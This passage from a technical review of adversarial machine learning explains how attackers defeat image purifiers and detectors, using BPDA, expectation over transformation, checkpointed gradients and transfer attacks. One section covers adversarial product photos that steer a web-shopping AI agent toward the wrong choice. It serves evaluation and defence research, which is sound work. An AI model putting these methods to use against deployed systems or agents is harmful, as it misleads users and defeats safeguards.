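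Attackers with full knowledge of the purifier did much better. Under DiffHammer, an attack designed for generative purifiers, the version of FlowPure trained on PGD images classified only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.2% when the PGD attacker didn't know about the purifier. Collaert and colleagues did not aim DiffHammer at the detection score or report how many of its images the detector would have flagged. They showed that the purifier fails, but that the detector would miss the same images is only inferred from the design.

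Evidence from a neighbouring task suggests that different ways of measuring reconstruction error can share a weakness. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked three methods that use reconstruction error to recognise AI-generated images. One compares pixels, another works with a compressed form of the image, and the third uses only an autoencoder. With full knowledge of the methods and a budget of 8/255, the attacks reduced the accuracy of all three to nearly 0%. Attacks optimised on one method and applied to another, with no knowledge of the target's training data, left average accuracy between 49% and 52%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the methods' common reliance on reconstruction error. They also found that a diffusion-based purifier gave little protection.

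The transfer results are easy to misread because half the test images were real and half were generated. One method scored exactly 50.00% with no variation between runs, which suggests that it gave every image the same label. If so, the transferred attack worked on all the images of one kind and none of the other. The experiment also didn't involve a stack like MagNet, where an input has to pass a detector and then fool a separate classifier.

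### Shared internal features

Some detectors use a network's internal description of an image instead of its pixels. Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026) did this in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification* to avoid depending on reconstruction error alone. Their autoencoder compresses each CIFAR-10 image into 128 numbers, and training pulls the images of each of the ten classes towards a fixed centre in this space. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest centre plus a tenth of the squared reconstruction error. The same autoencoder then rebuilds the image from the 128 numbers for the classifier.

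An attacker could exploit this by moving a cat image's 128 numbers close to the centre for dogs. The distance part of the anomaly score would then be low, and the autoencoder would probably rebuild something dog-like. A large reconstruction error could still reveal the attack, but that error has a small weight in the score. Matsumura and colleagues similarly suggest that the class centres may be too close together and that attacks may move images towards the wrong one, but they did not measure where the attacked images ended up.

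They attacked both parts. Their better version stopped 79.3% of attacks when the attacker knew only the classifier. When the attacker optimised through the autoencoder and ignored the anomaly score, only 0.2% of images passed the detector and were labelled correctly. The detector caught another 30.1%, at a threshold that also rejected 9.2% of normal images. With a looser threshold that rejected about 1% of normal images, it caught 19.9%.

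The defence did better when the attacker also tried to lower the anomaly score. The detector caught fewer images, 16.0%, but the classifier labelled 38.4% correctly after purification, so the defence stopped 54.4% in total. Matsumura and colleagues conclude that having to evade the detector gives the attacker less freedom to cause a wrong label.

The 54.4% figure overstates how well the defence resists an informed attacker. Someone who knows the whole defence can ignore the detector, and the defence then stops only 30.3% of attacks. A well-designed joint attack should do at least as well. The two goals may conflict, or the search may have balanced them badly, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

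DDAD ties its layers together with a single statistic. Its detector compares a batch of incoming images with a batch of known clean ones using *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). If k(a, b) measures the similarity of images a and b, then

MMD² = average k within batch 1 + average k within batch 2 − 2 × average k between batches.

The statistic is close to zero when images from different batches are as similar as images from the same batch. Zhang and colleagues first tune k to separate clean images from adversarial ones, then train the purifier to make the same statistic small while keeping the classifier's answers correct.

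The similarity k depends partly on features from the classifier's second-to-last layer. If an attack gives a cat image the features of an ordinary dog, the classifier will label it "dog", and this part of k will look normal. This is an inference from the design. The second term in k could still reveal the change.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. They prove, for a simplified two-class problem, that

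error on adversarial images ≤ error on clean images + d₁,

where d₁ measures how much the distributions of clean and adversarial images differ. An attacker who evades detection by making d₁ small would therefore also cause fewer errors. But they note that d₁ is hard to estimate from samples, which is why DDAD uses MMD. A small MMD between two batches doesn't guarantee a small d₁, so the proof doesn't rule out an attack that evades the real detector.

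DDAD kept 67.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against an attack that took the whole defence into account. As printed, however, the attack algorithm adds MMD to the quantity the attacker maximises, which makes the batch easier to flag and sends it to the purifier. An attacker would normally want to lower MMD, because DDAD passes unflagged images straight to the classifier. If the code matches the printed algorithm, the 67.5% does not show how DDAD performs against an attacker trying to avoid the purifier.

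Mixing adversarial images with clean ones was a simpler way to get past the detector, and it worked to some extent. DDAD judges each batch of 100 images as a whole, so it can miss a few adversarial images among clean ones. As the adversarial share rose from zero to about 30%, accuracy over the whole batch fell from above 90% to about 80%. Zhang and colleagues explain that the detector often accepted such batches as clean, so the adversarial images were not purified.

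### Training data and base models

A purifier and a detector can share a weakness even if they use separate networks. If both learn what is normal from the same photographs, both may make mistakes on anything rare in those photographs. DDAD's layers also learn from adversarial images made by the same attack method, so an attack that leaves different traces might get past both. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DDAD still worked well against other attack methods, but those tests have the limits described above.

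Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet is the best evidence that separately trained networks can fail together. Their autoencoders had different parameters from the target's, yet attacks on them transferred to the target almost every time. The two sets of autoencoders had similar designs and training data, and the experiment does not show which similarity mattered more. Wang and colleagues found that attacks also transfer between purifiers of different designs, but they make no such claim about detectors.

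Many systems now start from the same pretrained model, which could make a purifier, a detector and a classifier fail on the same inputs. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on how developers adapt the model. Their six classifiers all started from CLIP, but on the same set of adversarial images, the median-filter test ranked an adversarial image above a clean one 98% of the time with EFFORT and 41% with the worst of the six. The amount of retraining did not explain the difference. A shared base model is therefore a reason to test whether two layers miss the same inputs, but it does not establish that they will.

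## Optimising an attack through a purifier

Purifiers tend to do well against attackers who ignore them. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, in front of an image classifier. With no attack, the classifier labelled 70.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. PGD against the classifier alone, at a budget of 4/255, only lowered *robust accuracy*, the share of attacked images still labelled correctly, to 65.7%. When the attack took JPEG into account, robust accuracy fell to 8.7%.

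### Why a change tuned to the classifier washes out

Suppose a purifier replaces two neighbouring pixel values, a and b, with their average, and the classifier's score for a wrong label is a − 0.6b. An attacker who looks only at the classifier raises a by ε and lowers b by ε, which would add 1.6ε to the score without the purifier. But the average stays the same, so the attack has no effect after purification. An attacker who knows about the averaging instead raises both pixels by ε, so both purified values rise by ε and the score rises by 0.4ε.

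The purifier has weakened the attack to a quarter of its strength, and on some images that will be enough to save the label.

PGD can find changes that survive purification if the attacker replaces the loss of f(x) with the loss of f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient is

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), with z = g(x).

The last factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient, evaluated at the purified image. J(x) describes how strongly each input pixel affects each purified pixel. The unaware attacker leaves out J(x), and most of the effort in attacking a purifier goes into computing or approximating it.

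### Purifiers without usable gradients

JPEG rounds numbers, and a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded numbers unchanged, so J(x) is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced *backward-pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA) for such cases. The attacker runs the real purifier to get the purified image and the loss, but replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient.

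With the simplest substitute, the attacker assumes that the purifier returns its input unchanged, takes the classifier's gradient at g(x) and applies it directly to x. A more careful attacker trains a network to imitate the purifier and differentiates that network.

Räber and colleagues tested attacks on Hyperprior, a learned compression model. PGD with gradients computed directly through Hyperprior left accuracy at 78.8%, the same as with no attack, but an attack that ignored Hyperprior lowered it to 48.8%. Knowing more about a defence can't make an attacker worse off, so the 78.8% must have come from useless gradients. BPDA confirmed this, lowering accuracy to 10.9% with the simple substitute and to 1.0% with a trained imitation.

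### Random purifiers

Some purifiers draw fresh random numbers for every input. The gradient from a single run then favours changes that work with those particular numbers, and the next run will draw different ones. With *expectation over transformation* (EOT), the attacker raises the average loss over many runs instead:

gradient ≈ (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(gᵢ(x)), y),

where gᵢ is the purifier with its i-th set of random numbers. Averaging over N runs shrinks the random part of the gradient by a factor of √N, or about 4.5 for 20 runs.

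The computation required rises quickly. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used 20 purifier runs at each of 200 PGD steps on CIFAR-10, or 4,000 purifications per attacked image.

### Diffusion purification and its long chains

DiffPure (2022) made purification with diffusion models popular. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. DiffPure gives it a mixture of the input and random noise,

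noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · random noise,

in the hope that the perturbation disappears along with the noise.

In a setting that Lee and Kim often used for CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels out of 255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each value by at most 8 levels, so the noise at any single pixel is usually much larger than the attacker's change.

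The purifier's noise doesn't necessarily outweigh the attack as a whole, for the same reason that tiny changes worked on the panda image. If a linear classifier gives all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image weights of the same size, the perturbation moves its score about ten times as far as the noise typically does. For such a classifier, the denoising step would have to remove most of the attack's effect.

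Lee and Kim found that as they added more noise, accuracy on harmless images fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

Denoising can take a hundred or more calls to a large network. Computing an exact gradient in the ordinary way requires storing the intermediate results of every call, so memory use grows with the number of calls. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 denoising steps in a processor's 40 gigabytes of memory.

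DiffPure's designers avoided this problem with the *adjoint method*, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards along the chain. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver. Other evaluators used BPDA, which needs no gradient through the purifier. Lee and Kim proposed a shorter chain that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker computes gradients through the short chain and tests the resulting image on the full purifier. *ADBM* (2024) objects that this still doesn't give the full gradient.

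*Checkpointing* does. The attacker runs the whole chain once and saves only the image after each step. Working backwards, the attacker then recomputes one step at a time, obtains its gradient and discards the rest:

∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂xₜ₋₁/∂xₜ

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports that checkpointing doubles computing time but keeps memory use constant. The paper applies it to a purifier that takes 1,500 small noisy steps guided by an energy function, where ordinary gradient computation ran out of memory after 150 steps. The purifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 49.8% under BPDA and 6.1% under an attack with exact gradients.

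BPDA is a poor replacement for a gradient that exists but is computationally demanding. Against DiffPure, Lee and Kim measured 81.5% robust accuracy under BPDA and 46.8% with the short chain. This is probably because a purified image can look much like its input even though the purifier responds to small changes very differently from the simple function BPDA substitutes for it.

### How DiffPure's reported robustness fell

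The DiffPure paper reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Lee and Kim got a similar figure, 74.4%, when they used PGD with the adjoint method, so their lower figure of 46.8% came from better gradients. They found that AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, was weaker here than PGD with EOT, leaving robust accuracy at 63.6%.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) adds a second loss at intermediate steps because the classifier's gradient might vanish or explode on its way back through thousands of layers. This loss pushes each partly denoised image away from the matching image in the noising phase. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. Du and colleagues later purified each of DiffAttack's images 50 times, combined the classifier's outputs, and measured 61.6% accuracy. Their own attack, which uses exact gradients, reduced accuracy to 42.8% on the same measure.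 They warn that testers overstate an attack's strength if they stop at the defence's first random failure and count it as a success.

DiffHammer (2024) deliberately counts random failures. According to *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), its argument is that an attacker can keep resubmitting the same image until the purifier's random noise makes it fail. A login system might block the attacker after ten attempts, so DiffHammer treats an image as safe only if ten purified copies all get the right label. If each copy independently has a 10% chance of failing, at least one of the ten fails about 65% of the time.

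Kassis and colleagues add that some systems, such as spam filters, may allow unlimited attempts, so an attacker can succeed if the defence has almost any chance of failing. They also found mistakes in earlier checkpointing code, including slight mismatches between the time steps used in the forward and backward passes. After correcting these mistakes, they repeated the ten-copy test with a standard attack.

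| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | An image counts as correct if | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's designers, 2022 | one purified copy gets the right label | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | one purified copy gets the right label | 46.8% |
| DiffAttack, 2023 | one purified copy gets the right label | 46.9% |
| DiffHammer, 2024 | all ten copies get the right label | 22.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues | all ten copies get the right label | 17.2% |
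| Kassis and colleagues | the most common label among ten copies is right | 39.5% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | the combined output over 50 copies is right | 42.8% |

The figures for DiffHammer and from Kassis and colleagues are for a larger classifier than the others, so small differences mean little. Most of the apparent fall in accuracy since 2023 comes from the stricter way of counting. When Kassis and colleagues tested a single purified copy using their corrected gradients, accuracy was 48.1% after only ten attack steps, close to what Lee and Kim had found.

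The ten-copy figure suits a system where the attacker can retry and a single success does the damage, but it overstates the danger if the attacker gets only one attempt.

All these attackers had full access to DiffPure, and none had to avoid a detector as well. Wang and colleagues' PGDTransfer does not need full access to DiffPure.

### Voting over purified copies

The defender can purify several copies of the image and return the most common label, so that one unlucky purification doesn't decide the answer. Kassis and colleagues found that this *majority vote* raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 17.2% to 39.5%. GDMP, a diffusion purifier that uses the original image to guide denoising, also improved, but only from 7.0% to 16.8%.

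Voting can't correct every image, because it makes the more likely outcome even more likely. Suppose each purified copy gets the wrong label with probability 30%, independently of the others. A vote over 11 copies is then wrong about 8% of the time, but if the probability rises to 70%, the vote is wrong about 92% of the time. An attacker therefore needs a change that works for more than half of the random draws.

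Kassis and colleagues looked for such changes among smooth, low-frequency ones, where neighbouring pixels shift together. Random noise masks these broad shifts less easily than sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. They adapted a watermark-removal method that learns a separate smoothing filter for each pixel. With voting over 128 copies, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%. On ImageNet, where they could run only eight copies, it fell to zero for all three classifiers.

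These results aren't directly comparable with the table, because the attack didn't limit the change to each pixel to ε. Kassis and colleagues instead limited a learned measure of visible difference, using a threshold from earlier work. A defence could do better at a fixed ε and still fail against changes that people barely notice, which are arguably the more realistic threat.

### Whether the attack steers the diffusion model

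Kassis and colleagues also challenge the main theoretical reason for trusting diffusion purifiers. In theory, the probability that the purifier turns x into a particular image z is proportional to

p(z) · exp( −α‖z − x‖² / (2(1 − α)) ),

where p(z) is the density of natural images at z. An adversarial image that would almost never occur naturally has a tiny p(z), so the purifier should almost never produce one.

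This holds only if the diffusion model correctly estimates the direction towards natural images at every step. But the model is a trained network, and the attacker chooses its input. Kassis and colleagues prove that following the gradient of f(g(x)) in effect optimises the diffusion model's behaviour along the whole denoising path. They conclude that the real target becomes the diffusion model rather than the classifier, and that the diffusion model starts to generate images that the classifier misclassifies. Its weights stay fixed, but its output at each step depends on the attacker's image.

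The theorem identifies what the attacker optimises, but only experiments can show how far a given budget can push the result. An attack can succeed even when the purified image looks natural. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory behind DiffPure does not guarantee that the purified image belongs to the same class as the original. For example, the purifier could turn a picture of a cat into a natural-looking picture of a dog.

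If ordinary gradients already steer the diffusion model, specialised attacks should add little. The experiments mostly fit this. With corrected gradients and majority voting, DiffAttack's extra loss made no difference against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and helped by about two points against GDMP. On ImageNet it did worse than the plain attack, leaving robust accuracy at 42.2% rather than 32.8%. Accurate gradients seem to matter more than additions to the loss, though that would also be true under other explanations.

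### Purifiers that are harder to attack

Some purifiers keep part of their robustness when the attacker optimises through them. Räber and colleagues studied compression models that invent plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, to replace what was lost. They attacked one of these models, CRDR, which has an adjustable level of realism, on ImageNet at 4/255 with up to 400 PGD steps and exact gradients.

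| CRDR setting | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low realism | 46.1% | 16.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| high realism | 62.0% | 36.1% | 20.8% | 19.2% |

Part of this advantage exists before any attack, because realistic images are easier to classify. But the high-realism setting also kept about 31% of its original accuracy after 400 steps, while the low-realism setting kept about 17%. Räber and colleagues argue that hidden gradients don't explain the difference. Exact gradients worked better than BPDA against the realistic model in ten-step tests at 4/255, and accuracy had nearly stopped falling by 400 steps. At 16/255, accuracy dropped to 1.3%.

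The ten-step figure of 36.1% would have made the defence look almost twice as strong as it was. CRDR is also fast enough to test properly. It purifies 100 images in 1.5 seconds, while Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier takes over an hour. Räber and colleagues criticise Lee and Kim for testing their purifier only with the attack that had broken DiffPure, instead of designing a new one for it.

NADD adds much more noise than DiffPure. To keep the image recognisable, denoising pulls it towards a point a small random distance from the input. The pull has to stop before denoising ends. When Nguyen and colleagues let it continue, robust accuracy was close to zero because the purifier rebuilt the attacker's perturbation.

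They report 44.23% robust accuracy on 512 ImageNet images at 4/255 and call it a record for both purification and adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacked images. The previous best purifier in their comparison, Lee and Kim's, reached 42.15%.

However, the two figures come from different attacks. Nguyen and colleagues used AutoAttack on ImageNet, while Lee and Kim used PGD with EOT, which they had found to be stronger against diffusion purifiers. On CIFAR-10, NADD's accuracy was 71.1% under AutoAttack but 59.5% under PGD with EOT, so the ImageNet comparison doesn't show that one defence is more robust than the other.

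The evidence for NADD is better on CIFAR-10, where it scores 59.5%, compared with 55.8% for Lee and Kim's purifier under the same type of attack. NADD also needs fewer than 40 denoising steps, so Nguyen and colleagues could compute full gradients. They leave attacks tailored to NADD's noise and correction steps to future work, so its robustness against a determined attacker remains uncertain.

### Purifiers for AI agents' screens

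AI agents that read web pages as images face the same problem, because anyone who supplies a picture for a page can alter that picture. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers in front of an agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent had to choose the requested product from five on a simulated shop page. The attacker changed each pixel value in the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable.

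Lin and colleagues first built attacks using knowledge of the agent's model but not of the purifier. They then optimised attacks through each purifier, using BPDA for JPEG and checkpointed gradients for diffusion. The table shows the share of 60 attacked pages on which the agent still chose correctly.

| Purifier | Attacker unaware of it | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
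| added random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| diffusion, four denoising steps | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| the same, with more noise over most of the page | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Most of JPEG's protection disappeared once the attacker knew about it. The diffusion purifiers did much better, and the extra noise helped most against the adaptive attacker. It also lowered accuracy on unattacked pages by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the standard version.

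The estimates are rough because they come from only 60 pages, and the 95% interval for the standard diffusion purifier runs from 45% to 70%. The attack may also have stopped too early. When Lin and colleagues extended it from 60 to 180 steps and added a restart, accuracy on 20 pages fell from 95% to 80% for a simpler diffusion purifier with one fixed noise level. They therefore treat the adaptive-attack figures for diffusion purifiers as upper limits on robustness.

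## One attack that passes many different purifiers

Keeping a purifier private denies attackers the full access they had to DiffPure. Wang and colleagues asked whether images that defeat a public purifier also get past private ones.

An attack that beats one purifier may also beat many others, because purifiers share an aim. Those that achieve it well may let through the same kinds of change, even if one blurs the image and another runs a diffusion model.

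### The transfer test

Every defended system in the main test is a purifier followed by the same classifier f, a ResNet-50 not trained to resist attacks. Let gₛ be the surrogate purifier and gₜ the private target purifier. The attacker searches for an image x′ that makes f(gₛ(x′)) wrong, then submits it unchanged to the target system. The attack succeeds if f(gₜ(x′)) is wrong too.

The surrogate is DDIM, a lightweight diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, so its gradients are practical to compute. The attack, PGDTransfer, is PGD with the loss averaged over five purifier runs. It uses a perturbation budget of 4/255 and takes about 2.3 minutes per image. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept the attack simple. Its success therefore suggests that the purifiers have something in common, whereas a specialised attack might have transferred because of its added techniques.

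Each of the eight target purifiers received 500 attacked images. Three are simple: a mean filter, a Gaussian filter that adds a little noise and blurs the image, and JPEG compression at quality 20. The other five use diffusion models. Two of these adapt their noise to the image. DCDefense adds more noise in regions that seem important, and SSNI chooses a noise level for each image.

### Why the budget is small

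Wang and colleagues avoid the usual budget of 16/255 because changes that large could damage the picture enough to make many classifiers fail, even without a shared weakness. They illustrate the effect of the budget with OPS, an attack designed to transfer between ordinary classifiers. Images optimised on ResNet-50 fooled three other classifiers 71.9% of the time at 16/255 but only 14.3% at 4/255. At the smaller budget, OPS still fooled ResNet-50 itself 96.4% of the time, so the optimisation still worked and only the transfer had weakened. However, some of the fall in transfer would occur with any attack, because a smaller budget limits how much the attacker can change the image.

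Requiring one particular wrong label is a better check, since general damage would rarely produce it. OPS produced the required label on the other three classifiers 11.7% of the time at 16/255.

PGDTransfer did much better on the same check. When any wrong answer counted as success, it got past all eight purifiers on every image at 16/255, so the results showed no difference between the purifiers. When it had to produce a particular label, it still succeeded 80.9% of the time on average across the eight, compared with 2.4% for ordinary PGD, and damage to the image alone can't explain most of that success.

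### Results for eight purifiers

The table gives the share of wrong answers at 4/255. Ordinary PGD ignores the purifier. The last two columns show PGDTransfer with two different surrogates.

| Target purifier | No attack | Ordinary PGD | Surrogate: DDIM | Surrogate: mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0% | 100.0% | 87.6% | 51.4% |
| mean filter | 13.0% | 31.4% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian filter | 11.0% | 32.8% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
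| JPEG | 10.6% | 19.4% | 82.2% | 35.8% |
| DiffPure | 4.8% | 6.0% | 63.6% | 7.4% |
| MimicDiffusion | 7.6% | 24.8% | 80.8% | 44.4% |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 8.8% |
| DCDefense | 4.4% | 6.0% | 69.6% | 9.8% |
| SSNI | 2.2% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 13.2% |

Wang and colleagues report average success rates of 80.4% for PGDTransfer through DDIM and 25.7% for ordinary PGD. Both averages include the unprotected classifier, which raises the figure more for ordinary PGD because it always succeeds there. Over the eight purifiers alone, the averages are 79.5% and about 16.5%, so the gap is wider than in the published averages.

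Wang and colleagues say they used only images that every system labelled correctly before the attack, but the no-attack column shows errors for all eight purifiers. Randomness can't explain this, because the mean filter and JPEG always give the same output for the same image. The images were probably those that the unprotected classifier labelled correctly.

Some reported breaches may therefore be errors that would have happened anyway. Subtracting the error rate without an attack gives a lower limit on the share of images where the attack turned a right answer into a wrong one, which is 58.8% for DiffPure and 53.4% for ContrastDiff. The correction is too small to change the main result.

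With the same surrogate, PGDTransfer also beat attacks designed specifically for diffusion purifiers. DiffAttack came closest, with an average success rate of 76.8%, counting the unprotected classifier. Averaging the loss over more purifier runs raised PGDTransfer's success rate against DiffPure from 49.0% with one run to 63.6% with five and 67.4% with ten, though ten runs took 21.4 minutes per image. Using more denoising steps in the surrogate helped less, with a success rate of 63.0% for two steps and 64.0% for five.

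The remaining protection also disappeared quickly as the budget grew. At 8/255, PGDTransfer succeeded at least 97% of the time against every purifier.

### The choice of surrogate

Images optimised through the mean filter fooled the classifier behind DiffPure 7.4% of the time, barely more than the 4.8% error rate with no attack. Images optimised through DDIM got past the mean filter 94.2% of the time. An attack that beats a strong purifier may therefore beat many weaker ones too, but the reverse does not hold.

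Wang and colleagues attribute this to what each purifier removes. A mean filter leaves the attacker many usable changes, including some that a diffusion purifier would erase. An attack optimised through the filter can rely on those changes and then fail against the diffusion purifier. DDIM leaves fewer usable changes, so those that survive it are more likely to survive other purifiers.

Newer tests by Lin and colleagues, on web pages viewed by AI agents, gave broadly similar results. Some of their attacks were optimised to survive random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur, but not diffusion purification. With JPEG compression as the defence, the agent chose the wrong product on most pages. It chose the right product on 85.0% of pages with DCDefense, 56.7% with SSNI and only 31.7% with DiffCAP, which is also a diffusion purifier.

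Diffusion purifiers thus did not always resist these attacks. Lin and colleagues found that the amount of noise mattered more than the use of a diffusion model. Against a broader set of attacks, raising a fixed noise level from 4.8% to 17.5% of the diffusion model's full range increased accuracy from 33.3% to 75.0%. For an attacker choosing a surrogate purifier, how much it removes probably matters more than its type.

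The same effect occurs within a single method, JPEG compression. Lin and colleagues first hardened attacks on text-heavy photographs against JPEG qualities from 60 to 95. A defence that compressed more heavily, at quality 20, kept 70.6% accuracy. When they added an attack hardened against qualities down to 10, accuracy fell to 58.5%.

### Adversarial sensitivity maps

Wang and colleagues wanted evidence of a common weakness beyond the attack success rates themselves. They developed *adversarial sensitivity maps*, which show where a purifier's output still responds to changes in its input. For one purifier and one image, the procedure is as follows:

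1. Purify the original image to get a baseline. For random purifiers, average ten runs.
2. Add or subtract 16/255 at every pixel value, choosing each sign at random, and purify the result in the same way. Do this with five different sets of signs.
3. Subtract the baseline from each of the five outputs. Ignore any difference of 2/255 or less.
4. Give each pixel value a label of 0, −1 or +1, depending on how the output responded there.

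Suppose the five random changes to one pixel value have the signs +, −, +, +, −. The label depends on how the purified value moves. The movements shown here are made-up numbers, in levels out of 255.

| Changes in the output | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, −1, +2, +1 | 0 | the purifier removes the noise |
| +5, +4, +6, +3, +5 | −1 | the output moves the same way whatever the sign of the noise |
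| +5, −4, +6, +1, −5 | +1 | the output still depends on the noise, so an attacker may be able to use this place |

To compare two purifiers, Wang and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of their maps. If the maps have n₁ and n₂ non-zero labels, this equals

(places with the same non-zero label − places with opposite labels) / √(n₁ · n₂).

A value of 1 means the maps are identical, and 0 means no overall agreement. Averaged over 100 images, the similarity was positive for every pair of purifiers, including pairs whose methods are very different. The maps also suggest that purifiers seldom restore the original pixel values and more often push the output in a fixed direction regardless of the noise.

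This fits the idea of a shared weakness, but the similarity score also counts shared strengths. It rises wherever both purifiers' maps have the label −1, which marks places where an attacker has little influence. Two maps made up entirely of −1 would have a similarity of 1, even though neither purifier left the attacker anything to use. Comparing only the places labelled +1 would test the idea more directly.

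The maps also measure responses to random noise at 16/255, while the attack makes carefully chosen changes at 4/255. A purifier can treat these very differently. The maps don't involve the classifier either, so they can't show whether a change that survives purification would alter the label.

Similarity between two purifiers is the same in both directions, so it can't alone explain why the choice of surrogate matters so much. Wang and colleagues therefore also consider how many sensitive places a purifier leaves, and recommend a surrogate with few. This explains the failure of the mean filter, though their evidence is mainly example maps and three surrogates.

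### Weaker transfer among robust classifiers and encoders

Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on adversarially trained classifiers. They built the maps for these from the classifier's gradients, labelling each pixel value with the gradient's sign, or with 0 if the gradient was tiny. Similarity was positive between adversarially trained classifiers but near zero for pairs that included an ordinary one. Attack transfer, measured relative to how easily each target could be attacked directly, followed the same pattern.

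The absolute success rates were low. At 4/255, images optimised on one of four adversarially trained classifiers fooled the other three 5.8% of the time on average (range 1.4% to 13.6%). Direct attacks on each classifier succeeded 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. OPS transferred no better than plain PGD, with an average of 5.9%. Wang and colleagues predict that stronger attacks may eventually expose these classifiers too.

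A shared architecture was not enough for transfer. Attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025), a larger study, found much stronger transfer, though with a perturbation budget of 16/255. It trained 36 classifiers adversarially and tested transfer between selected pairs. Adversarially trained targets kept 48.09% accuracy against attacks made on ordinary classifiers, but only 13.16% against attacks made on other adversarially trained classifiers. Both kinds of attack had the same budget, so its size alone can't explain the gap. However, attacks made on adversarially trained classifiers may also do more visible damage to the object, and at 16/255 that effect is hard to distinguish from a weakness the classifiers share.

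Awad and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism. In their example, an adversarially trained classifier relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. Changing those body parts would probably affect any classifier that had learned to look for them.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in systems that answer questions about images. They kept the language model fixed and changed only the visual encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the language model. Attacks on the ordinary encoder CLIP transferred to three adversarially trained encoders at most 0.6% of the time. Attacks transferred between those three encoders 6.0% to 11.8% of the time. These rates are low, but direct attacks on the same encoders succeeded only 12.8% to 13.8% of the time, so the attacks that transferred best worked nearly as often as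 direct ones.

### The shared classifier and the missing combinations

The purifier results depend on the attacker having the parameters of the target's classifier, which a real attacker may not have. The surrogate and every target used the same ResNet-50, because Wang and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of the purifier. They argue that sharing a classifier does not guarantee transfer, because attacks through the mean filter used the same classifier and mostly failed against the diffusion purifiers.

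That shows a shared classifier is not sufficient, but it may still be necessary. Without purifiers, PGD images made on ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled three other ordinary classifiers only 2.8% of the time. A company that keeps both its purifier and its classifier private could therefore be much safer than the 79.5% average suggests. But changes that survive purification may transfer better between classifiers than ordinary PGD changes do. Wang and colleagues did not vary the purifier and the classifier at the same time.

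They list the noise and step settings of each purifier but not which diffusion model it uses. If some targets used the same public model as the surrogate, that may explain part of the transfer. It would not explain why the attack also gets past JPEG and the two filters, which contain no diffusion model.

Wang and colleagues give a success rate for each purifier but do not report which purifiers each image got past, so the results cannot show exactly how often the purifiers failed together. The rates do set some limits if every purifier received the same images. Adding up the eight rates shows that the average image got past 6.4 purifiers. For the average to be that high, at least 18% of images must have got past seven or more. The share that got past all eight could be anything from zero to 58.0%.

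The test also did not put purifiers in series, with the second receiving the first one's output. An attack that beats two purifiers separately might fail against f(g₂(g₁(x))), or the first purifier might have little effect on how well the second works.

Wang and colleagues left out transfer between different kinds of defence, such as from adversarial training to purification. They also left out detectors, which they expect to behave like ordinary two-class classifiers and not to share weaknesses in the same way. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet is a reason to doubt that expectation, because it transferred past separately trained detectors as well as purifiers.

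### Switching at random between purifiers

A defender might keep several purifiers and choose one at random for each image, so that the attacker can't know which one to prepare for. Wang and colleagues argue that this fails if one image can get past most of them. They did not test random selection, but their results imply that images made through DDIM would succeed 79.5% of the time if each of the eight purifiers were equally likely to be chosen. Always using ContrastDiff would reduce this to 58.0%.

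Random switching may still help against an attacker who would otherwise tailor the attack to ContrastDiff. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when it helps for two classifiers. Their result also covers two purifiers in front of a classifier, provided that the purifiers themselves use no randomness. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each system. Let s be the share on which the attacker can fool either system, but no single altered image fools both. If the defender chooses between the systems with equal probability, the attacker's best success rate is

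(η₁ + η₂ − s) / 2.

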